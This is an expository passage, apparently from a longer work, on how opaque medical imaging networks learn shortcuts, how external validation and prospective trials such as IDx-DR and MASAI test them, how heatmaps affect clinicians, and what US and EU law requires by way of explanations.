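Heatmaps gave only part of the explanation. The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and it was correct for over 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. Its heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the left or right side of the body. But when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 areas, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A developer who saw the token highlighted and covered it would have left most of the clues in place.

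Using a network only in the hospital that supplied its training data may not solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with light and dark reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

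### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

During the pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Often all the positive images came from one source and all the negative images from another, so a network could score perfectly just by recognising the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt networks of this kind for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. Their positive images were 408 X-rays that others had collected from scientific papers and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers trained and examined hundreds of versions, because chance in training can produce different networks from the same instructions.

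The networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked some other explanations for this loss. Simpler networks had the same problem, and the loss remained when a Spanish X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it. Networks trained on the Spanish images, which came from a single region, did badly on the original collection.

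The external test showed that the networks had a fault but didn't identify it. Heatmaps often highlighted the markers for left and right, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders, and sometimes the lungs. Since a heatmap can highlight something that a network doesn't use, DeGrave and colleagues tested the markers directly by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The swap raised the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about a million and lowered the positive image's by a factor of about 280. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, only four raised the negative image's odds more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive image's odds more.

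In its account of the study, the university's Allen School (2021) reports that the models ignored clinically significant signs in favour of such features. In the study itself, DeGrave and colleagues conclude more cautiously that a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

They also conclude that hospitals should not use such networks without explanations of this kind. Their results only partly support this, since the external test alone showed that these networks were unfit for use. The heatmaps and the swapped markers were more useful for working out what to change. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that changing the network's design had made little difference, while changing the data had made a large one. They advised that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images.

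Developers can look for some shortcuts before they train anything. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes programs that each check a collection of X-rays for one kind of shortcut. In the paper's tests, sharpness and contrast helped to predict the label in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. These checks take few resources, but they detect only the kinds of shortcut that somebody has written a program for.

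### What a lower score elsewhere means

A network can also do worse in a new place without having learned a shortcut. *NeuroPlast* (2026) reports on a model trained on chest X-rays of children in Guangzhou. Its accuracy was 97.9% on that collection and 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. But its AUC on the new images was 0.949, so it still ranked patients well. It detected 99.4% of the pneumonia cases but wrongly flagged 41% of the normal X-rays, so it mainly needed a different threshold.

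The same study found a more dangerous failure in a skin-lesion model trained on images from Vienna. The model detected 45.2% of melanomas there but only 18.6% in Barcelona. External validation measured both failures accurately, but the researchers would have needed further experiments to find out whether the Barcelona result came from a shortcut, different patients or different cameras.

Zech and colleagues add that a score can rise in a new place. For example, if the training hospital's labels are full of mistakes, a network may do better on a collection of clear cases labelled by hand by a doctor. A stable score is therefore also weaker evidence than it looks, because a gain from easier cases could hide a loss from a shortcut.

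### Shortcuts that work everywhere

External validation can miss a shortcut if it also works at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from X-rays in both of their collections. If men tested positive more often in both collections, a network could do fairly well on both by recognising men.

Surgical ink is a more worrying example. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, so ink in a photograph can predict that the mole is cancerous. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and colleagues tested how violet ink affected a convolutional network already approved as a medical device in Europe. The ink raised the network's melanoma scores, so it flagged significantly more harmless moles, as Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for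 analysis training* (2019) reported. The researchers found this because they suspected ink and tested its effect directly. Validation in other clinics could easily have missed the problem, because doctors there may also mark suspicious moles.

More training images of the same kind would not help. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues point out in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that a doctor who marks a mole in ink may know things that the photograph doesn't show. The network with the best possible score on such photographs would therefore have to use the ink. But if a clinic uses the network to decide which moles are suspicious, nobody will have marked them yet.

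Zech and colleagues describe the same danger with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and the tube is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network that detects tubes could score well at every hospital whose X-rays include treated patients, but miss the collapse in patients who arrive in an emergency department without a tube. A separate test on untreated patients would reveal this, but someone has to think of running it, and a heatmap that highlights the tube might prompt them to.

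### Equal scores, different networks

D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network on the same images several times, changing only the random starting values. The copies were almost equally accurate on the usual test, but their accuracy differed much more under conditions that were absent from training. This problem can occur even when the data contain no shortcut.

Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On ordinary photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two copies with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs could therefore easily score 17% and 22% on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict which copy would be more accurate on pixelated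 ones.

The same thing happened with ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. D'Amour and colleagues tested them on images from a type of camera that had supplied no training images. The copies' AUCs varied more on these images than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images did not seem to explain the difference. Two of the copies gave probabilities that matched the actual rate of disease almost equally well for the four familiar cameras, but for the new camera one copy's probabilities matched it clearly better than the other's.

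This is Breiman's Rashomon effect with more serious consequences, because the equally accurate networks give different answers to new patients. A good trial of one network therefore provides little evidence about a retrained copy, even if the developer used the same data and code. Regulators who rely on testing need to approve one exact set of weights.

If equally accurate copies of a network differ in how well they work with a new camera, a developer can choose one that works well with it without losing accuracy on familiar cameras. To find such a copy, D'Amour and colleagues recommend "stress tests", which measure performance on altered images, unfamiliar equipment or particular groups of patients. The developer must still guess which changes the network will encounter in use.

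### An eye test without an eye doctor

London's conditions for using an opaque model include a prospective trial, which avoids much of this guessing by running the system in the kind of place where people will use it. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR, which decides from photographs of the retina, without a doctor reviewing them, whether a person with diabetes should see an eye specialist. The developers locked the software before the trial began, so they could not adjust it to the results.

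The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care sites. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same eyes. A specialist reading centre graded those images to provide the right answers. Among the 819 people whose results the researchers could fully analyse, the system flagged 173 of the 198 with disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with disease that it flagged) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of people without disease that it cleared) was 90.7%. The researchers had set minimums of 85% and 82.5% in advance.

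An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection, which means it missed 3 in every 100 people with disease. In the clinics, the system missed about 13 in every 100. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to the clinic study's stricter grading standard, less experienced photographers and less selective choice of participants. Even so, the system did well compared with eye specialists, whose average sensitivity against the same grading standard was between 33% and 73% in earlier studies.

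The US Food and Drug Administration then authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. This is a success for people who favour testing, although IDx-DR isn't entirely opaque. It has separate detectors, most of them convolutional networks, for known signs of the disease such as bleeding, and another program combines their outputs. This design resembles a concept bottleneck, so the trial doesn't show how a network without such named parts would have performed.

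It also tested the system for only one disease. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the system did not flag six of them. Nobody had designed it to find glaucoma, but a patient who hears the eye test was clear may not know that.

The trial measured agreement with specialists' grades, not whether patients kept their sight. Some later evidence about benefits to patients comes from a randomised trial, cited in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026), in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye screening to 100%. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, so a slightly less accurate test that people take could prevent more blindness than a more accurate one they miss.

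### Mammograms in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) went further. It randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI, then waited to see which cancers each kind of screening had missed. The trial used Transpara, which is based on a convolutional network (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, 2026). In Sweden, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, and only those with high scores went to two radiologists, while the rest went to one. The software also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

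Finding more cancers at screening isn't enough to show a benefit, because some of them might never have caused any harm. The main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the results for nearly 106,000 women:

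| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the result is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to treat AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase. They narrowly did so, but they did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless says that AI-assisted screening achieved the 12% reduction, whereas an expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) correctly calls the reduction non-significant.

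The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. According to the expert panel, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers brings the totals to 7.95 and 6.76, so sensitivity was about 80% with AI and 74% without. If some of the extra cancers were harmless, finding them would raise the sensitivity without helping anyone. The panel thinks harmless cancers are unlikely to be the main explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

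AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) notes that screening programmes are short of radiologists. A health service could reasonably adopt the software for this reduction alone, if it finds at least as many cancers and raises no more false alarms. It could make that decision without knowing which features the network uses.

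However, MASAI tested radiologists working with the software, so it doesn't show how safe the software would be on its own. Even a trial this large can miss a fault that affects few women. Suppose the network makes more errors on images from an unusual scanner, and 1,000 of the women in the AI group had their mammograms on it. At the average rate, one or two of them would develop an interval cancer. If the fault doubled that rate, there would be only one or two more, too few to distinguish from chance. A radiologist who noticed odd heatmaps from that scanner, or a developer who tested the network separately on its images, would have a better chance of finding the fault.

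England has begun a larger trial, EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will provide evidence from a different screening programme. Its size will also make smaller faults easier to detect, although a problem with one rare type of scanner could still go unnoticed.

### After the trial ends

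A trial tests particular software on particular equipment and patients, and all of these change. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compares version 1.7 of a commercial mammography model with version 2.1. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. Nobody could have worked out from a trial of the older version that the update would improve the results for screen-detected cancers but barely change those for interval cancers. In MASAI, the highest score determined which mammograms got a second reader, so an update could change the radiologists' work as well as the software's accuracy.

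Changing equipment causes a similar problem. The makers of IDx-DR later adapted it to a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one image of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and a narrower view. They tested the system again rather than assume that the 2018 results still applied. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes the new prospective study, which took place at eight primary-care sites and had goals that they discussed with the Food and Drug Administration. D'Amour and colleagues' experiment with an unfamiliar camera supports this kind of retesting, but a new study for every small change would be too expensive.

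Hospitals have to monitor the system between trials, which is hardest when it works alone. Specialists examine only the people whom an autonomous eye test flags, so they soon find false alarms but not missed cases. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* observes that autonomous systems gain speed and reach but lose continual feedback. Mammography programmes eventually learn about missed cancers, but interval cancers can take two years to appear.

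Hospitals can get quicker warnings by tracking how often a network flags an image, which they can do without knowing the correct diagnoses. This would probably have exposed the chest X-ray model from Guangzhou within days, since it flagged 41% of normal images in the new collection. It would work much less well for the skin model. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 lesions, of which 50 are melanomas. The model would detect about 23 melanomas at the Vienna rate and about 9 at the Barcelona rate. Ordinary variation in the number of false alarms could easily hide a difference of 14.

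The more reliable method is to have specialists re-examine a random sample of the people the system cleared. In the IDx-DR trial, 25 of the 581 people it cleared had the disease, or about 4%. If a new camera doubled that share, a sample of 100 would contain about 9 missed cases instead of 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of 400 would contain about 34 instead of 17, which would be fairly clear evidence of a fault. A clinic that bought the system because it had no eye specialist would have to find one to re-examine those 400 people, and again after the next change.

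## Who is helped by an explanation, and what the law requires

A clinic that must retest a network after every change could save time if an explanation showed its staff where to look for faults. A doctor reading a patient's scan needs a way to tell whether the network is right about that patient. The patient may mainly want to know what the network's score means for her, and a regulator wants evidence that the device is safe.

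### Engineers as the main users

In 2019, explanations mostly went to engineers. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods, and the rest discussed how organisations had used them. Of the eight uses they list, five were for engineers who wanted to check or repair a model. The other three were for loan officers, risk analysts and online content moderators, and none of the eight gave an explanation to the person affected by the decision.

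The interviews suggest several reasons for this. Explanations often clashed with what subject experts believed, sometimes because the model had picked up an accidental correlation. Such a clash can help an engineer investigate the model, but a company will hesitate to show it to a customer. Some explanations also took too long to compute or risked revealing private training data. One research scientist said that senior managers had pushed for explanations, though these sometimes became a formality. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020), which came out of a workshop with policymakers and companies, also reports that explanations were not reaching people outside the organisations that built the models.

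These findings describe practice several years ago. Most of the organisations that had used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, which promotes good practice, so they were probably keener on explanations than most organisations.

A newer example suggests that developers can also misjudge what clinicians want. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) follows a team that built a system to predict cerebral palsy. The team first gave clinicians only the prediction, to see what they would ask, and expected questions about the system's inner workings. Instead, a specialist who had just examined a patient wanted to compare her own judgement with the system's prediction of a 1% risk. In another case, one clinician saw signs of the condition and two did not. The clinician who had seen them went to that part of the recording, and the group compared their observations with what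 the system had detected.

Forty patients and doctors who discussed an algorithm for predicting survival with an implanted heart pump cared more about whether its training data were sound and relevant than about how it computed its answer. A developer could tell them about the data without explaining how the model works.

### Heatmaps and a biased model

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants took part. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease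 was a cause.

Each clinician first diagnosed two patients alone and then six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the model was one the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the areas the model had used. When the model was biased, the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as an elderly patient's low bone density.

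| Help from the model | Change from the clinicians' own accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | -11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | -9.1 points |

The harm from the biased model was far larger than the benefit from the ordinary one, and heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost. The result is compatible with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so heatmaps may help somewhat, but clinicians can't rely on them to prevent the errors a biased model causes.

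Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. In this experiment they had to notice that the bright area on the heatmap was bone, realise that bone is of little use in diagnosing pneumonia, and then distrust the prediction. No heatmap could show them that the model was using the patient's age.

### When the explanation makes doctors agree faster

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and two other institutions compared two kinds of explanation in 2022. They showed 220 US doctors, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays with advice they said came from an AI assistant. A panel of radiologists had chosen the cases and written the advice, which was wrong in two of each doctor's eight cases. Some doctors saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly supported the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease to compare with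 the patient's, much as a prototype network would show.

| Accuracy of the doctors' diagnoses | With a box | With a typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The box raised doctors' accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice was correct, a statistically clear difference, and lowered it by 2.5 points when the advice was wrong, which could easily be chance. Taking both figures at face value, the box raises a doctor's overall accuracy whenever the advice is right more than a quarter of the time. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, although some harm patients much more than others.

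The doctors also agreed with the advice more quickly when they saw a box, whether or not the advice was right. The researchers call this "simple trust", which means relying on advice without verifying it. It saves time and helps when the system is correct, but it could make a wrong answer more dangerous. The doctors didn't rate either kind of explanation as clearly more useful than the other, so a developer who only asked for their opinions would have missed the effect.

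The experiment has two important limits. Every doctor saw some explanation, so it can't show whether either kind is better than none. Radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples by hand, which made these explanations better than many a real network would produce.

### Why some experiments show a benefit

Other experiments have compared explained predictions with unexplained ones. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner and colleagues asked radiologists whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. One group saw only the system's prediction, and the other also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% without heatmaps and 83.8% with them. This measure is the average of two percentages: the share of X-rays with a lesion that a person flags, and the share without one that they clear. The difference of 4.7 points is statistically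 significant, though the true effect could be as small as 1.1 points.

Radiologists with and without heatmaps detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, so the improvement must have come from the healthy X-rays. The averages imply that radiologists cleared about 68% of these without heatmaps and 77% with them, so the heatmaps seem to have prevented false alarms.

This result is compatible with the Michigan experiment because the readers and their tasks were different. A lung lesion is visible in one place, so a radiologist who sees a highlighted area can check whether it contains a lesion. The clinicians in the Michigan experiment were not radiologists, and they had to choose among diseases that can affect much of the lungs. A heatmap is probably most useful to someone who can recognise the evidence unaided and only needs to know where to look.

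Showing doctors a heatmap may help them little more than showing them the prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the system's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. Much of the research on this question is weak, and the review rated only eight of about 50 studies as having a low risk of bias.

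Many studies measure trust instead of accuracy. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* found that explanations raised trust in four of seven studies of medical imaging. Higher trust is good only if the system is reliable. Eiband and colleagues showed in 2019 that explanations with no real content could produce about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones.

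*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* suggests that explanations should lower users' confidence in software when it is wrong. In interviews about software that assesses how far a cancer has spread, users put the most trust in the explanation that most resembled clinical reasoning, but it also took the most mental effort. Another kind let users check whether individual lesions were real but didn't show whether the software had combined them sensibly. A third, more abstract kind lowered users' confidence when it exposed errors in the overall decision.

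### Whether to require explanations in medicine

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (*Science*, 2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should not insist on explanations. They were criticizing post hoc explanations that imitate an opaque model, not models that people can read directly.

Their main complaint is that such an explanation gives "ersatz understanding". A doctor feels they understand the model better, but the reasons given may have nothing to do with how it reached its answer. A tiny change in an image can also produce a quite different explanation. If something goes wrong, investigators may follow a plausible reason that played no part in the mistake. A legal requirement would also force developers to avoid models that are hard to imitate, which in image recognition may be the most accurate.

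Babic and colleagues recommended that regulators assess how a device performs when its intended users operate it. They wanted more clinical trials for high-risk devices, since manufacturers had brought most AI devices to the US market by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without a trial. They also suggested letting doctors and patients change the inputs and see how the output changes, which gives them some sense of how a model behaves but is not meant to explain why it produces a given output.

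Joshua Hatherley, Lauritz Munch and Jens Christian Bjerring replied in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (*Hastings Center Report*, 2026). They accept that these explanations only approximate what a model does, but argue that they can still be useful, just as scientists learn from models and idealisations that are literally false. They cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. They also rely on Senoner's radiologists, who were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

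The comparison with scientific idealisations is only partly convincing. A physicist who ignores friction knows what they have left out and roughly when it will matter, while a doctor looking at a heatmap usually knows neither. The evidence from radiologists is stronger because it depends only on whether people made better decisions with the heatmap, not on whether the heatmap was faithful.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring also think that developers can reduce the risk of blind trust. Developers could make users record their own judgement before seeing the system's answer, make them wait 30 seconds for it, or offer several explanations at once so that users have to think about which is right. The radiologists in Sweden and the doctors in the Johns Hopkins experiment worked under different conditions, so each remedy would need its own test.

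Explanations need not come from the model. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) proposes "institutional explanations", which include who designed the system, how they tried to avoid bias and how they worked with its users. Babic and colleagues similarly point out that many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug and reasonably rely on the regulator's approval.

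The two sides disagree more about what follows from the evidence than about the evidence itself. Babic and colleagues oppose requiring explanations, while Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring defend the option of using them. A regulator could satisfy both by making heatmaps optional and treating any that are included as part of the device. A maker who wants to include one should show in a trial that clinicians do at least as well with it as without it, including when the network is wrong.

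### What members of the public choose

Patients bear the cost of a wrong answer, so their own preferences matter. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, roughly representative of England, who spent five days hearing witnesses and discussing the choice. They then voted on three imaginary systems in four settings:

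| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In both medical settings, a large majority chose the system that explained nothing. One group compared receiving a kidney to a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors put more weight on explanations, partly because people could learn from them and because they make a system's bias easier to find and correct.

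Babic and colleagues make an exception to their argument for decisions about scarce resources, such as dialysis machines, where they think fairness may justify a readable model even if it is less accurate. The kidney vote fits poorly with this exception, because nearly all the jurors preferred accuracy in a similar case. However, their comments were about wasted kidneys and failed transplants, so they may have thought of the decision as finding the best match rather than ranking people by need.

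Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2022, in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. People in their surveys thought it more important to understand an AI system when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, but in those same conditions they put accuracy first if they had to choose.

The jurors had to choose between accuracy and explanation because the organisers made the least explained system the most accurate in every case. The organisers set the accuracy levels to give a clear choice, not to match real systems. The votes therefore don't show that patients are indifferent to explanations. In the kidney case, 13 of the 36 jurors still thought it very or fairly important for a person to receive one. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reads the same juries as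 evidence of ambivalence. If a readable network were as accurate as an opaque one, as Rudin thinks is often possible, most of the jurors' reasons for choosing the opaque one would no longer apply.

### A cancer risk score from an ordinary mammogram

Vedaldi compared the woman in his mammogram example with one who has a dangerous genetic variant. Scientific American reported in 2016 that he thought choosing a preventive mastectomy was already hard with a known variant, and would be harder with an unknown risk factor. A known variant at least has a name, and doctors can look for it in the woman's relatives and study how it causes cancer.

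Software similar to the network in Vedaldi's example reached the US market in 2025. On 30 May, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Clairity Breast, software from the company Clairity that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next five years from a screening mammogram. Like Mirai, it estimates risk rather than diagnosing cancer. Applied Radiology's *FDA Clears First AI Tool to Predict 5-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2025), based on the company's announcement, says that the software identifies subtle patterns that may be invisible to the human eye.

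The authorisation letter, in which the FDA (2025) calls the software Allix5, sets out the evidence that the maker of any such device must provide:

- The test images must be independent of the training data and represent the patients, equipment and image quality that the software will meet in use.
- The scores must separate women who develop cancer from those who don't, and must also match the actual rate of cancer.
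- The maker must report both measures for each test site, type of imaging system and relevant group of patients.
- The output must be reproducible when the equipment or the patient's position changes.
- After the launch, the maker must keep checking performance, look for the causes of any change and tell users how well the software currently works.

The second requirement matters a great deal to a patient. If the software gives 1,000 women a 3% risk of developing cancer within five years, about 30 of them should develop it. If 60 did, the 3% figure would mislead all 1,000 women, even if the software had ranked them perfectly against other women. According to Xtalks' *Clairity Breast Becomes First FDA-Authorized AI to Predict Breast Cancer Using Mammograms*, the company validated the software on more than 77,000 mammograms.

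These conditions closely resemble London's for opaque models, except that the FDA does not require a prospective trial comparing patients' health with and without the software. They would also reveal many of the faults that external tests have found, because the maker must report results separately for each site and imaging system. The FDA requires a technical description of the model, including its inputs and outputs, but does not require the maker to explain why a particular woman's score is high.

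The patient can learn only a percentage. AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction* explains that the software analyses the mammogram separately from the radiologist and produces a five-year risk that can then go to the patient. The FDA requires a warning that the output is not meant to guide the reading of the images. A curious patient might ask for a heatmap, but one that sent the radiologist back to a particular part of the breast would be hard to reconcile with that warning.

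The FDA recognises that people may misunderstand the score. A woman with a low score may think she has no risk and skip her next screening. A score that is too high may lead to unnecessary scans or preventive treatment. The FDA's remedies are instructions, warnings and monitoring. Doctors must also consider other clinical information.

So Vedaldi's dilemma now arises in practice, but usually in a milder form. If a high score leads to an extra scan, the woman doesn't need to know what the network found, because the scan will provide separate evidence. If she is considering surgery, it matters much more whether the network has detected something in her tissue or has been misled by, say, an implant missing from one image, as happened with AsymMirai. A well-calibrated score shows how often women with that score develop cancer, but not whether she is a typical case.

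### US rules on reasons

The FDA's approach to Clairity lets the maker offer explanations but doesn't require them. Other parts of US policy give explanations more importance. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors is not a medical device if, among other conditions, doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption, however good its explanations are, so a convolutional network that reads scans must meet the device rules, which rely mainly on evidence of performance.

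The University of Michigan notes that FDA guidance also calls for the logic of AI models to be transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review it. Such guidance isn't legally binding. Principles that the FDA published with Canadian and British regulators in 2024 define transparency as giving people suitable information about a device's purpose, development and performance, and about its logic "when available", which it may not be for an opaque network.

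### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law goes further for some decisions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, because the law mentions such a right only in its introductory remarks.

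The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) settled the point in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit assessment. The firm that made the assessment told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. This was misleading as an explanation of the refusal, because the score pointed to the opposite result.

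The court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The firm couldn't meet this obligation by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. It also couldn't refuse because the process was too complicated to explain. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. If a firm believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

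This duty requires giving reasons but not disclosing the model's internals. It also seems to exclude an explanation that is only plausible, because the principles given must be those the system actually applied. A heatmap that looks the same for a network with random weights would be hard to defend under that standard.

The court's suggestion about changed data works well for a credit score, where a firm can say that a higher income would have led to approval. It is less useful for an image, because the smallest change that reverses a convolutional network's answer is often an adversarial one. Telling a patient that her result would have been different if thousands of pixels had been imperceptibly brighter would be accurate but would explain nothing to her. A network that first predicts named findings could give a much better explanation.

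Few medical networks currently fall under this rule, because a doctor usually makes the decision. But the rule may still apply when someone else makes the final decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held in an earlier case about a German credit agency that producing a score can count as an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. A hospital that sent women for further tests purely because of a network's score might therefore have to explain the score. The rule would probably apply even more clearly to an eye test that decides which patients should see a specialist without a doctor's involvement. Automated decisions that use health data also need the patient's explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest.

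### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must give organisations that use these systems clear instructions, covering accuracy, known limits and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output. They must also design each system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its results, stay aware of the risk of trusting it automatically, and override it. The Michigan experiment suggests that the design duty will be hard to meet with heatmaps alone.

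The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, for listed uses including credit scoring and emergency triage. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. It doesn't cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient whose scan was analysed by a network would normally have to rely on the GDPR.

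*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. When the Act passed, those products included many medical devices.

| Rule | Who gets the information | What they get | Reasons for one person's result |
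|---|---|---|---|
| US rules for breast cancer risk software | Regulators and doctors | Test results, limits and warnings | Not required |
| GDPR, solely automated decisions | The person affected | The procedure and principles actually applied | Required in plain terms, without the full algorithm |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The organisation using the system | Instructions, accuracy and limits | Help with explaining the output, where applicable |
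| AI Act, listed uses | The person affected | The system's role in the decision | The main elements of the decision |

Most of these rules require someone to supply information about a system, which a company can do even if nobody understands how its network works. A duty to give reasons for one person's result is harder to meet with an opaque network, and it could change which networks companies build. The maker of an eye test with separate detectors for bleeding and other known signs can tell a patient which sign led to the referral. The maker of a single opaque network might be able to offer only a highlighted patch of the retina, and would have to show that the network used that patch.
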